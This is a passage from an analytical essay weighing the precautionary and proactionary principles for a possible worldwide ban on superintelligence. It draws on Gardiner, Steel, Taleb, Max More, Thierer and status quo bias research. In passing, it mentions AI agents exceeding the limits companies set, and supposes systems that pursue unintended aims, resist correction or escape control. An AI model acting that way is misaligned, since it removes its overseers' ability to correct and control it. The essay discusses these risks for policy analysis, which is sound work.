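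Disagreement among experts should not be enough to stop the precautionary principle from applying, because uncertainty would then once again be a reason for doing nothing. The knowledge condition should not require experts to agree, but it should require more than an imaginable threat. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, requires a plausible threat, meaning one supported by scientific arguments, such as a coherent explanation or an analogy with something known. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be very improbable.

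### Gardiner's restricted principle

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The chooser picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, a chooser following maximin picks the first, giving up a chance of 15 to guarantee at least 6 instead of 5.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to keep what is sensible about this rule by confining it, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, the probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the choosers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying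 insurance. A homeowner pays a small premium so that a fire won't ruin her.

Advanced AI fits Gardiner's condition about probabilities fairly well. Ball's and Tegmark's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 9,000, and neither is based on a record of similar cases. Anyone who trusts one of these estimates can weigh the risk in the ordinary way, and so has less need of Gardiner's principle.

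Whether extinction is realistic is more contentious, because Ball objects that nobody has shown how it would happen. But the condition requires only a credible threat, not a likely one, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed that companies already have trouble keeping AI agents within the limits they set. Although these problems fall well short of extinction, they give the worry a basis in how AI systems behave, which is probably enough to meet the condition.

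Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin compares the worst outcomes of both options, so it favours the ban only if the ban guarantees something better. Gardiner's critic Steel makes this explicit in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, where he restates the conditions to require that the precaution be sure to avert the catastrophe. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example of what can happen when a precaution isn't sure to do so.

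A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. It would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of doing nothing is a dead lake, at −12, and the worst result of the treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, so under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice.

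A worldwide ban on superintelligence resembles the iron acetate case if the ban could fail. Some government might train a system in secret, and the world would then suffer both the burdens of the ban and the catastrophe. A strict follower of maximin would therefore have to reject the ban. This seems absurd, since the burdens of a failed ban hardly matter next to extinction. It suggests that maximin is a poor guide when a precaution might not work, rather than that the ban is a mistake.

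A rival rule, minimax regret, handles such cases better. It compares each result with the best one the chooser could have had in the same circumstances. Leaving the lake alone when the chemical would have saved it falls 7 points short of the best result, and adding the chemical needlessly falls 5 short, so the rule recommends the treatment. It would also tend to favour an uncertain AI ban if the ban might prevent a large enough disaster. But it also counts forgone benefits, so someone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous gains could greatly regret a needless ban.

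Advanced AI has the most trouble meeting Gardiner's remaining condition, the one about gains. The guaranteed minimum here is life with present technology plus whatever AI the ban still allows. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about anything beyond that, but a patient with an incurable disease would care very much. Ethics Unwrapped lists vaccine development and protein structure prediction among the benefits at stake, though a ban on superintelligence could still allow specialised systems for such work. Ball doubts that any workable legal definition would be so narrow, and expects a ban to cover systems like his imagined mathematician. If he is right, the ban gives up much more than Gardiner's condition seems to allow.

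The length of the halt also matters. A short one would only delay most benefits, though people who died in the meantime would never receive them. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last for decades.

The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more generously, taking it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, AI meets the condition however large the benefits of superintelligence, as long as extinction is one of those outcomes. Many people would agree that it is. They would then have to defend the less plausible claim that even a minute risk of extinction should outweigh a very large and nearly certain benefit.

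Gardiner's principle therefore gives good support to a narrow ban that is sure to work, but much less to a broad or unreliable one. Steel thinks this is a general defect. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, several different rules recommend it and hardly anyone objects. Real policy disputes involve hard trade-offs, and Gardiner's easy cases don't show which rule to follow when a precaution requires large sacrifices or might fail. AI planners and decentralists disagree about how much sacrifice a precaution would require and how reliably it would work.

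Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a rule that can handle such trade-offs. Under it, a cautious chooser gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, but still counts the good ones. For example, the chooser might weight the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the worse one.

Suppose that permitting superintelligence has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −500, while a ban is worth 0. In ordinary expected value, permission is worth 90 − 50, or 40, so the government should permit it. Under Buchak's rule, with the probability of the benefit squared, permission is worth 0.81 × 100 − 0.19 × 500, or −14, so the government should forbid it. If the benefit were worth 200, permission would be worth 67 under the same rule, and the government should permit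 it. Unlike maximin, Buchak's rule takes into account the size of the benefit people would give up under a ban.

Buchak argues that when people choose for others without knowing how much risk those others would accept, they should assume the others are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This is a good reason for caution about AI, but it applies to a government that imposes a ban as well as to a company.

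### When the principle forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known objection is to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that because regulation creates risks too, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

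For example, the strong principle both requires and forbids a worldwide AI ban. It requires the ban because superintelligence might kill everyone, but forbids it because the ban could also do serious harm. If a nuclear-armed country refused to join and kept training, enforcing the ban by threatening its data centres could start a war. Inspectors able to find every hidden cluster of chips might also give a government the means to watch its opponents. Even if enforcement went smoothly, the ban would delay medicines, and people would die as a result.

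Defenders call this a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. Both points fairly describe the philosophical literature, but legislators in Hawaii tried to enact something very close to the straw man.

A bill introduced there in 2024 would have created a state office to decide whether and when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. In its central passage, quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, the drafters wrote that the state must "adhere to the precautionary principle", which they said shifts the burden of proof to innovators and requires regulation of any substantial possible risk "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". They also called for "affirmative proof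 of safety" from AI developers. They seem to have taken their definition, directly or indirectly, from Sunstein, the principle's leading critic. It follows his almost phrase by phrase, but adds the word "substantial" and leaves out the part about high costs.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that developers would have to prove that a product would never harm anyone anywhere. This overstates the wording, but the passage sets no standard of proof, so officials could have asked for nearly that much. The magazine also cited the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that a society that permits no trials until it can rule out errors will keep its existing hazards, because trying things is how it learns to reduce them. Max More defends his proactionary principle with similar complaints. Thierer wanted regulators to treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty and to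 rely on evidence of actual harm, mostly under existing law.

The bill did not become law. If it had, its own principle would have counted against it, because an office that kept a good diagnostic tool out of Hawaii's hospitals would have created a substantial possible risk to health.

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection in 2002 to a rule he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy if there is even a mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe. But the remedy might also cause one. Van den Belt gives the example of greenhouse gases, where the rule would require people to cut their emissions because a climate disaster is possible, and also to emit more because an ice age is possible.

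The same goes for AI. Superintelligence might destroy humanity, and a ban might prevent humanity from building the one system that could have stopped a lethal pandemic. If possibility is all that counts, these scenarios cancel out, as would any others that either side invented. A planner needs some evidence that AI systems could escape control, and a decentralist who predicts a permanent surveillance state needs some evidence that enforcement would lead to one.

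Requiring some evidence does not rule out false alarms. Read and O'Riordan think regulators should accept that risk, since missing a real danger is arguably far worse. They praise the British campaign against leaded petrol in the early 1980s, which contradicted the accepted view of eminent health scientists. Van den Belt gives an example of a false alarm. In 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from a genetically modified maize harmed monarch butterfly larvae, and Greenpeace demanded an immediate stop to growing transgenic crops. Researchers later found that monarchs were unaffected in the American Midwest, where farmers grew the maize on a large scale. A false alarm that halted AI for decades would do far more harm than one that delayed a variety of maize.

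A minimum standard of evidence answers Manson's objection better than Sunstein's. It rules out the ice age and the invented pandemic, but some dangers of regulation are real enough to meet it. Steel makes this point against philosophers who hoped that such a threshold alone would rescue the principle. When the threat and the dangers of the precaution both meet the standard, the principle still recommends and condemns the same measure.

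### Steel's reply

Steel rejects two other ways to avoid this problem. Some philosophers say that a precaution aims at one particular danger, so other dangers are irrelevant. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is being cautious about infection, regardless of antibiotic resistance. Steel sees no reason to ignore resistance when setting medical policy, and an AI planner has no better reason to ignore war and surveillance. Others say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government acts when it passes a regulation, so this distinction also counts against harmful regulations.

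His own version begins with a requirement similar to the Rio Declaration's, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Governments should therefore avoid decision methods that uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost–benefit analysis that can't begin without probabilities. Sunstein calls such weak principles trivial, because no reasonable person insists on absolute proof before taking precautions. But people did insist on something close to it for several hazards of the last century, and some people in the AI debate do so now.

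Steel then lets the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the response vary from case to case, but requires the response to be proportionate, so that a more severe and more plausible threat justifies a more aggressive precaution. He divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency.

Steel answers Sunstein by requiring consistency. The version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. One version he favours would restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. According to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel thinks that a carbon tax does not qualify, because its estimated cost of 1% to 3.5%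 of the world's annual output by 2050 is large but not catastrophic. This version can therefore recommend the tax without also counting against it.

The precautionary principle may not consistently recommend a worldwide AI ban. Planners can describe a mechanism by which superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, such as a system that pursues unintended aims and resists correction. Decentralists can describe a mechanism by which the ban would cause one, such as a coalition bombing a rival's data centre and the rival retaliating with nuclear weapons. If both mechanisms are plausible, the version of the principle that supports the ban also opposes it. Steel uses pre-emptive war, particularly the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of an action that the principle can't justify if no version of it recommends that action consistently.

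The planner could try to avoid this problem by requiring stronger evidence. Steel's procedure for setting the requirement, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to fix a safety target and then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent answer. But a stricter condition could easily hurt the planner's case more. If the condition became "something similar has nearly happened before", nuclear crises would meet it but extinction by AI would not.

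A different precaution would be better. The United States and China might agree on a halt because both feared the outcome, monitor each other's chips, and respond to violations with sanctions instead of air strikes. Such an agreement would be less effective against a determined cheat, but it has no obvious path to nuclear war and would have a good chance of meeting Steel's test. A licensing law in a single country would meet the test more easily, but it would do nothing about training elsewhere.

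The efficiency test selects the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. Amodei's thresholds are less burdensome than a halt, so they are preferable if they protect people well enough, which Miotti denies. Steel's test can't resolve that disagreement, but it requires Amodei to give evidence that thresholds are adequate and Miotti to give evidence that nothing less burdensome than a ban is. Steel adds that governments must not use such comparisons as an excuse for endless delay.

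Manson objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This matters for AI because a ban's consistency could depend on whether a permanent surveillance state counts as a catastrophe, and reasonable people would disagree about that. Manson also objects that Steel's scheme applies precaution several times: when scientists assess the evidence, when governments choose a method of decision, and when regulators apply a rule. An AI regulator could make this mistake by adding a safety margin to test results that already included one. Assessors can prevent this by stating the margin they used, though doing so is tedious.

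### Risks of ruin

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors tried to strengthen the precautionary principle by narrowing it. They would apply it only to risks of ruin, meaning harm that is total, spreads through the whole system and allows no recovery. Ordinary risk management would cover everything else, including nuclear power, because even a terrible nuclear accident damages only a limited area. Where someone suspects a risk of ruin, they held that the activity's proponent must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

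Their main reason is that averages mislead when a loss is final. If a gambler repeatedly stakes everything he owns on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it, each bet is favourable on average. After ten bets his expected wealth is about six times what he began with, but the chance that he has any money left is only about 0.6%. The average is high because he would be enormously rich in the unlikely case that he won every bet. Similarly, if each new generation of AI models carried an independent 1% risk of human extinction, humanity would have roughly a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations, however useful the models were.

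This deals with much of Sunstein's objection. Delayed medicines and a smaller economy are serious losses, but society can recover from them, so they don't trigger the principle. A careful treaty would probably not trigger it either, though one that risked a large nuclear war might. In most comparisons between AI development and AI regulation, the strict burden would fall on the developer.

The word "suspects" is a weak point in the argument. Taleb and his co-authors thought that genetically modified crops posed a risk of ruin because the plants could spread and disrupt ecosystems worldwide. Farmers have grown these crops on a large scale since the 1990s without any sign of that. A few decades without a disaster don't rule out a rare one, but the example shows how easily a narrow category can expand when suspicion is enough for inclusion. The case for including superintelligence is stronger,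 since many of the people building it share the suspicion.

The total risk from repeated dangers also depends on what happens after the dangerous step. If a safely built superintelligence ended the danger, humanity would face the 1% risk once instead of 100 times. Going without superintelligence has its own risks. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats together carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, the chance over a century is nearly 10%. A decentralist could use Taleb's reasoning to argue against a long ban if they believed advanced AI would remove most of that risk, but they would need evidence that it would.

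## The proactionary principle

Max More also starts from the idea that going without a technology can be dangerous. More is a philosopher and a transhumanist, meaning that he wants people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In 2004 the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that he chaired, held a conference whose speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. More drew on their criticisms of the precautionary principle to draft a replacement, *The Proactionary Principle*. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) followed on 29 July 2005, and that November More (2005) sent an "almost-final" version to the institute's mailing list.

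In every version, the first component is that freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and that the burden of proof "therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". More's "therefore" skips a step, because safety is also valuable to humanity and the same reasoning would put the burden on anyone who endangers it. He needs another premise, perhaps that new technologies usually do far more good than harm, or that governments forbid useful things more often than they permit disastrous ones. Both claims are plausible for ordinary software, but a planner can accept them there and still doubt that they apply to superintelligence.

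The other components concern how to judge a proposed restriction. Regulators should count the benefits people would lose, consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. Under this rule of symmetrical treatment, a regulator who worries that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic should also count in AI's favour any natural pandemic it would help to stop. Under triage, remedies for "known and proven" threats come before action against hypothetical ones. Proportionality allows a restriction only where the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and limits it in proportion to that harm. Prioritisation ranks the remaining harms. Finally, decision-makers should arrange to revisit their decision later.

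More's periodic review would allow a halt to end, and Scher and colleagues also hope theirs will end some day, but the two proposals may place the burden of proof differently. More doesn't specify who has to prove what at the review. If his first component applies again, a halt lapses unless its supporters make their case a second time, so a review that found nothing new would end it. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had met the conditions for ending it, so the same review would prolong it.

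### More's charge against precaution

More accuses supporters of the precautionary principle of using labels to shift the burden of proof illegitimately. He says they present an activity's opponent as "responsible" and its proponent as reckless and greedy, so it comes to seem natural that the innovator should have to prove safety. In his view, activists can then impose their values without evidence or accountability for the results. His example is the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign organisation that opposed pesticides because traces of them might cause cancer. More thinks it overlooked the probability that restricting pesticides would raise cancer rates, though he offers no evidence of his own for that.

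Loaded labels can mislead people, but they don't show that the burden is in the wrong place. The organisers of Wingspread moved it because existing policy left victims to prove what had injured them. More's answer draws on the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before trial. But no court examines the evidence for a precautionary ban, and nobody takes responsibility for the harm if the ban is a mistake.

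The comparison with preliminary injunctions is a better argument. American courts normally expect the person who asks for one to show that irreparable harm is likely without it, and often to put up money in case the order proves unjustified. This supports More's view that the side seeking a restriction should make its case first. But courts don't always wait for an injury. They are most willing to act early when money could not repair the damage later, and planners believe the harm from superintelligence would be of that kind.

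### A possible, unproven and permanent catastrophe

Suppose a government is considering a halt to the training of superintelligence because such a system might kill everyone. Nobody has proved that it would, but the harm would be irreversible. The components of More's proactionary principle conflict on whether the government should impose the halt.

The proportionality test comes first. Max More would consider a restriction only if the harm has "both significant probability and severity". Extinction is severe, but he doesn't say how probable it must be. If the threshold depends on the stakes, as in Kaplow's equation, planners could pass the test with fairly modest evidence. But More makes probability a separate requirement, so on a literal reading an improbable harm fails the test however severe it is. A harm that passes is then discounted for how well people could adapt to it, but extinction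 gets no discount because no one could adapt to it.

Triage seems to count against the halt, because extinction by AI is hypothetical while cancer and malaria are "known and proven". More argues for triage because resources are limited, and money spent on speculative dangers can't go to real ones. This argument is weak against a rule that makes an AI company test its own models, since the company would not otherwise spend the money on malaria. It is stronger against a long halt, which might delay cures. But the claim that superintelligence would cure cancer is also hypothetical. If the government discounts the hypothetical danger, it should discount the hypothetical cure as well, and then triage doesn't favour either side.

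The ranking of harms is no more helpful. More puts immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible impacts above transient ones, but he doesn't state which criterion takes priority. On the usual view of the risk, extinction by AI would rank low on the first two and at the top of the third. If immediacy always took priority, regulators would deal with a slight harm this year before an extinction due in twenty years, which he can't have meant.

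He also tells regulators to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value", so it is more charitable to read his rankings as shortcuts for finding that measure. Imagine two measures that cost the same. One corrects a known fault in medical software that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. The other lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would prevent 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The second is better unless the estimated reduction in risk is at least 800 times too high. But More also wants forecasts to rest on available science, and no science yields that estimate. Resolving the conflict between his rankings therefore depends on how far to trust a number that nobody can check.

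More's concern for irreversible harm also applies only after someone has shown that the danger is probable enough to justify a measure. It then helps regulators choose among measures, but it doesn't lower the standard of proof for restricting the technology. His principle therefore probably means that training continues while the probability of catastrophe is unknown, and that addressing the catastrophe becomes a high priority once someone shows that it is significantly probable.

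The November draft moved triage into the same list as the preference for preventing irreversible harm, which made the conflict easier to see but did not resolve it. In that draft, More also added a component on trade-offs, which asks regulators to let people make their own where feasible. A dying patient can accept the risk of an experimental drug for herself, but the addition is of little use to a company that wants to train superintelligence, because nobody can accept a risk of human extinction only for themselves.

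More has since written about AI directly, including in the article "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood (2023), replying in *The rise of AI*, objected to the article's implication that humanity can only stop advanced AI or hurry to collect the benefits. If Wood reads him correctly, More had neglected his own demand to consider every reasonable alternative. At a January 2026 panel, More argued that excessive caution does existential harm of its own, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). That may be true, but this harm is as hypothetical as the danger it is supposed to outweigh.

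### From More to Thierer

In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly cut More's ten components to five. He kept the precedence of known threats over hypothetical ones but left out the priority for irreversible harms. He also replaced prohibition with "redirection", arguing that bans only move a technology to another place or use. His example is DDT, which he would move from spraying crops to protecting households against malaria. It is hard to think of a similar alternative use for a superintelligence that has escaped control.

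Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, brought the idea into American policy under the name "permissionless innovation". Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, credits the phrase to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who was thinking of private obstacles rather than government regulation. Thierer made it a doctrine about regulation. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he called it another name for More's principle and proposed it as the legal default for AI. Critics of an AI product would have to prove it risky, with an analysis that also weighs its benefits, and until then people could use it.

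More describes an elaborate procedure for weighing a technology, with explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, devil's advocates and review panels, and he gives responsibilities to those who develop technologies as well as those who restrict them. Thierer relies more on institutions that act after harm has occurred, such as product liability suits, recalls and consumer protection law. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe the role Thierer leaves to government as enforcing existing laws and encouraging self-regulation through "soft law", meaning standards and guidelines that are not legally binding. Thierer also warns of more commercial losses, predicting fewer services, higher prices and slower growth in *Permissionless Innovation*, while More writes about hunger, disease and ageing.

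Yet Thierer makes an exception for autonomous weapons, whereas More calls every version of the precautionary principle inadequate. Thierer accepts the principle as "the right default" for these weapons, which he notes people often describe as existential risks, because the catastrophic results of unrestricted use are "abundantly clear". He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The "or" leaves unclear how many of these features a harm must have. If one is enough, superintelligence qualifies once someone shows that it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. It probably doesn't qualify if a harm needs most of them, since nobody has shown that the catastrophe is highly probable or immediate. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* narrows the exception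 to a "concrete, near-term threat", which would exclude a permanent disaster expected in 2040.

Thierer's standard of proof is also demanding because it requires agreement. In a passage from his 2020 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), innovators may proceed "unless we can agree that a compelling reason exists" to stop them. Taken literally, this standard would let a determined minority keep a dangerous technology legal by refusing to agree. The Statement on Superintelligence has the reverse weakness, since a minority could keep a safe technology banned in the same way.

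The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, sets a heavy burden of proof in *Rules for Robots*. Anyone proposing an AI rule must first demonstrate that a problem exists and that it is substantial and "typically systemic", since a few isolated examples would not justify a rule. This standard is sensible for bias in hiring software, where investigators can count the cases, but an extinction would leave no series of cases to count. The institute does allow priority for existential risks once someone shows the danger to be "of sufficient magnitude", but the disagreement about extinction is almost entirely over its probability rather than its magnitude.

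By 2025 Thierer's argument leaned heavily on competition with China, which More never mentioned. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in April that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up in AI. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, he asked Congress for a national AI framework and warned against the "Europeanization" of American technology policy, which he blamed partly on state governments. He thus favours decentralisation much more for companies than for lawmakers. Rivalry with China is also a different reason to permit AI development. It would favour speed even if experiments taught nobody anything, and it would weaken if China agreed to stop too.

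His opposition to central control had not softened by the autumn of 2026. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*, which the R Street Institute published on 28 September, he and Nicholas Thielman said that the bill contained some of the most radical interventions in the history of American legislation. If they are right, that affects how much evidence the bill's sponsors owe, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence belongs with the autonomous weapons in his exception.

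### Compensation when nobody survives

More wants to deal with a technology's side effects through "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". The social theorist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska go further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They accept more risk-taking, with compensation for the people it harms. EncycloSearch describes their book as treating risk as an opportunity rather than a threat. Holbrook and Briggle report in *Knowing and acting* (2013) that Fuller had already proposed a welfare state that would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. He wanted the state to run this because he thought companies care too much about profit.

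Fuller's plan shows that a proactionary thinker need not be a decentralist. A government that heavily funded a single crash project to build superintelligence would accept enormous risks under a central design. Planners and decentralists could each include both bold and cautious people.

For many harms, compensation works well. If an AI system gives bad medical advice, the company can pay the injured patient, and the expected cost gives it a reason to be careful. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a company's only financial reason to reduce that risk is the value it places on its own survival. This is a problem for Kelly's view that punishing people for hypothetical harm "demeans justice", because any penalty for risking extinction has to be imposed while the harm is still hypothetical.

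Making companies pay in advance would not save the idea. American regulators value a reduction in risk that saves one life on average at more than $10 million. At $10 million, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, which is about seven times the world's annual output. Under Ball's improvised estimate of 0.01%, the total would be $8 trillion, still far more than any company could pay. These figures exclude everyone who would have been born later. People who refused the money would face the same danger as those who took it, so the payment would not amount to consent.

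A better fix would be to charge companies heavily for near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes its controls and does limited damage. People would still be alive to sue, and companies would have a reason to correct faults before they become fatal. This works only if near misses happen before the catastrophe and resemble it.

### How far the two principles converge

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that either principle can settle a policy. Their example is fracking, in which drillers force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. The worst outcome is polluted water for an environmentalist and a poor return for an investor, so both could claim to be cautious while recommending opposite policies. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was precautionary about fracking but proactionary about wind and solar power.

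Holbrook and Briggle place precaution and proaction on one continuum, which runs from acting with no prior knowledge to waiting for complete knowledge. Nobody serious holds either extreme position. Holbrook and Briggle would also replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". People would settle case by case who should reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which possible harms, and who should repair them. That would be useful for most AI products. For extinction, part of the discussion is pointless, because everyone bears the harm whatever people settle. Somebody also still has to decide whether training continues if the studies are inconclusive, which raises the question of the burden of proof again.

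They expect the two principles to lead to very similar policies, and much supports this. More's complaint about the burden of proof applies to Wingspread but not to the weaker Rio version, which doesn't assign one. Rio calls for cost-effective measures, and More calls for measures with the highest benefit relative to their cost. According to Holbrook and Briggle, the European Commission's 2000 guidance also limits precaution by proportionality, cost–benefit analysis and continued attention to new science. Someone following More and someone following Rio would probably agree on an inexpensive rule, such as letting outside evaluators test a model before release.

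The two principles would also lead to the same decision about burdensome rules if the probabilities were known. Suppose a halt would reduce welfare by 1 unit and prevent a catastrophe that would reduce it by 1,000. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Both principles would support it given good evidence that the chance is 2%, as long as More would count 2% as significant. Neither would support it if there were good evidence that the chance is only 0.01%.

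Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance lies between 0.01% and 2%. Neither supporters nor opponents of the halt can then show whether it is worth its cost. Under More's first component, training continues. Under the Rio version, people who judge the halt cost-effective may support it on evidence that More would find insufficient. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reasons in this precautionary way. It argues that unsettled science about an existential threat from AI could in theory require regulation, and criticises opponents who use the same uncertainty to ignore calls for it.

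Proportionality removes much of the disagreement, but not in cases like superintelligence, where experts' estimates fall far apart, on both sides of any plausible threshold. Max More also values the freedom to innovate in itself, so he might oppose a halt even if he expected it to do as much good as harm. Both sides could still support research to narrow the range of estimates, but they would disagree about whether a company may train its next model before the results come in.

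## Status quo bias and the choice of baseline

When the evidence can't settle whether a company should be allowed to train its next model, people often favour the status quo. More complains that the precautionary principle does this, but a decentralist who wants companies to carry on as they are also favours the status quo. Either preference could reflect status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. There are sometimes good reasons to keep what exists, and a preference based on them is not status quo bias.

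### An experiment with a safety budget

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question was about how a national highway safety commission should divide its research money between safer cars and safer roads. Each student saw only one version of it. Some chose among four possible splits, all presented as new. Others chose among the same four but read that the commission was already using one of them.

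When all the splits were new, only 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads, the least popular choice. The share was 52% when the commission was already using that split and 16% when it was using a different one. Pooling the answers to several such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option with 25% support in a neutral list would get about 38% as the status quo. Unpopular options gained the most support from being the status quo.

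The students had nothing at stake, and only 28 answered the neutral, four-option version of the budget question. But the result has held up fairly well. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with about 600 American participants and found strong support for the bias in three, including the safety budget, but not in the fourth, which asked which colour of car to take home.

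That exception suggests that part of what looks like bias in the budget question may be respect for an earlier decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that a student could sensibly keep the existing budget on the assumption that the commission had chosen it for good reasons. Nobody could assume that about the car, because the dealer had simply happened to receive a red one first.

### Good reasons for keeping what exists

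Richard Whately, an Anglican clergyman and logician, gave the classic defence of a presumption for existing institutions in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He argued that change is not good in itself, so the person who wants it should give a reason, and the defender of an institution need say nothing until somebody does. He compared the presumption to occupying a piece of ground, which the occupant keeps until someone gives a sufficient reason to move. Whately did not mean that existing institutions are probably good. The debate theorists Ehninger and Brockriede later put this more bluntly, calling presumption "always descriptive, never evaluative".

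Whately also saw a drawback, which is that someone who never has to defend a belief may never learn whether it is defensible. Polynesian islanders who met Christian missionaries began by asking why they should accept the new religion, and he thought that those who did accept it had better reasons for their faith than many English people who had grown up with it. Similarly, an AI company that never has to explain why its training runs are acceptable might never learn whether they are.

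A presumption of this kind establishes who should speak first but gives little guidance on how much they must prove. The other two reasons for keeping the status quo are more substantial because they bear on whether a change would be worth making.

One reason to keep the status quo is the cost of changing it. Hardly anyone doubts that metric units are better than American ones, but replacing every road sign, tool and textbook in the United States might cost more than it is worth. An AI treaty would also have large transition costs, since governments would have to find the chips, move them into monitored buildings and train inspectors. So would superintelligence if it made most jobs obsolete within a few years, and the people who lost their jobs would bear much of the cost.

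The other is that survival can be evidence of quality. If human hearts worked better at twice their size relative to the body, natural selection would probably have made them bigger. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but point out that it assumes the environment is still similar, selection has had time to find the best value, and what it selected for is what people now care about. For example, a taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce but can cause diabetes now that food is plentiful.

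A record of coping with many different shocks can also count in an institution's favour. Courts and liability law have built such a record over centuries, which is a fair reason to hesitate before replacing them. The present arrangements for frontier AI are only a few years old and have never had to cope with a system that could overpower its makers, so their survival so far is very little evidence in their favour.

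### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord devised a test to tell reasonable attachment to the status quo from bias. It applies to any quantity that could take many values, and their main example is human intelligence. Suppose scientists develop a safe, cheap treatment that would make people cleverer, and a critic thinks the results would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would invent deadlier weapons.

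The first step is to ask a critic of slightly increasing human intelligence whether a slight decrease would be good. Nearly everyone says no. The critic then believes that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Most levels are not, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were, and the critic has the burden of explaining why it is. A critic who has no explanation has probably been favouring the present level because it is the present level.

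Some people, such as the philosopher Michael Sandel, pass the reversal test easily. Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, but he also seems to think they already have too much, so he doesn't treat the present amount as ideal. The US President's Council on Bioethics did worse. In a 2004 report, it worried about much longer human lives, said it wouldn't want shorter ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, without explaining how all three could be true.

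The critic can also meet the burden with a good explanation. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, vehicles and doorways, so it makes sense to reject a change in height in either direction. Risk can be a good explanation if a change offers little and could do great damage. Uncertainty alone is not a good explanation, because the change may also turn out better than expected.

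Their second test, the double reversal test, deals with critics who rely on transition costs or risk. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. Should they add more poison to prevent this?

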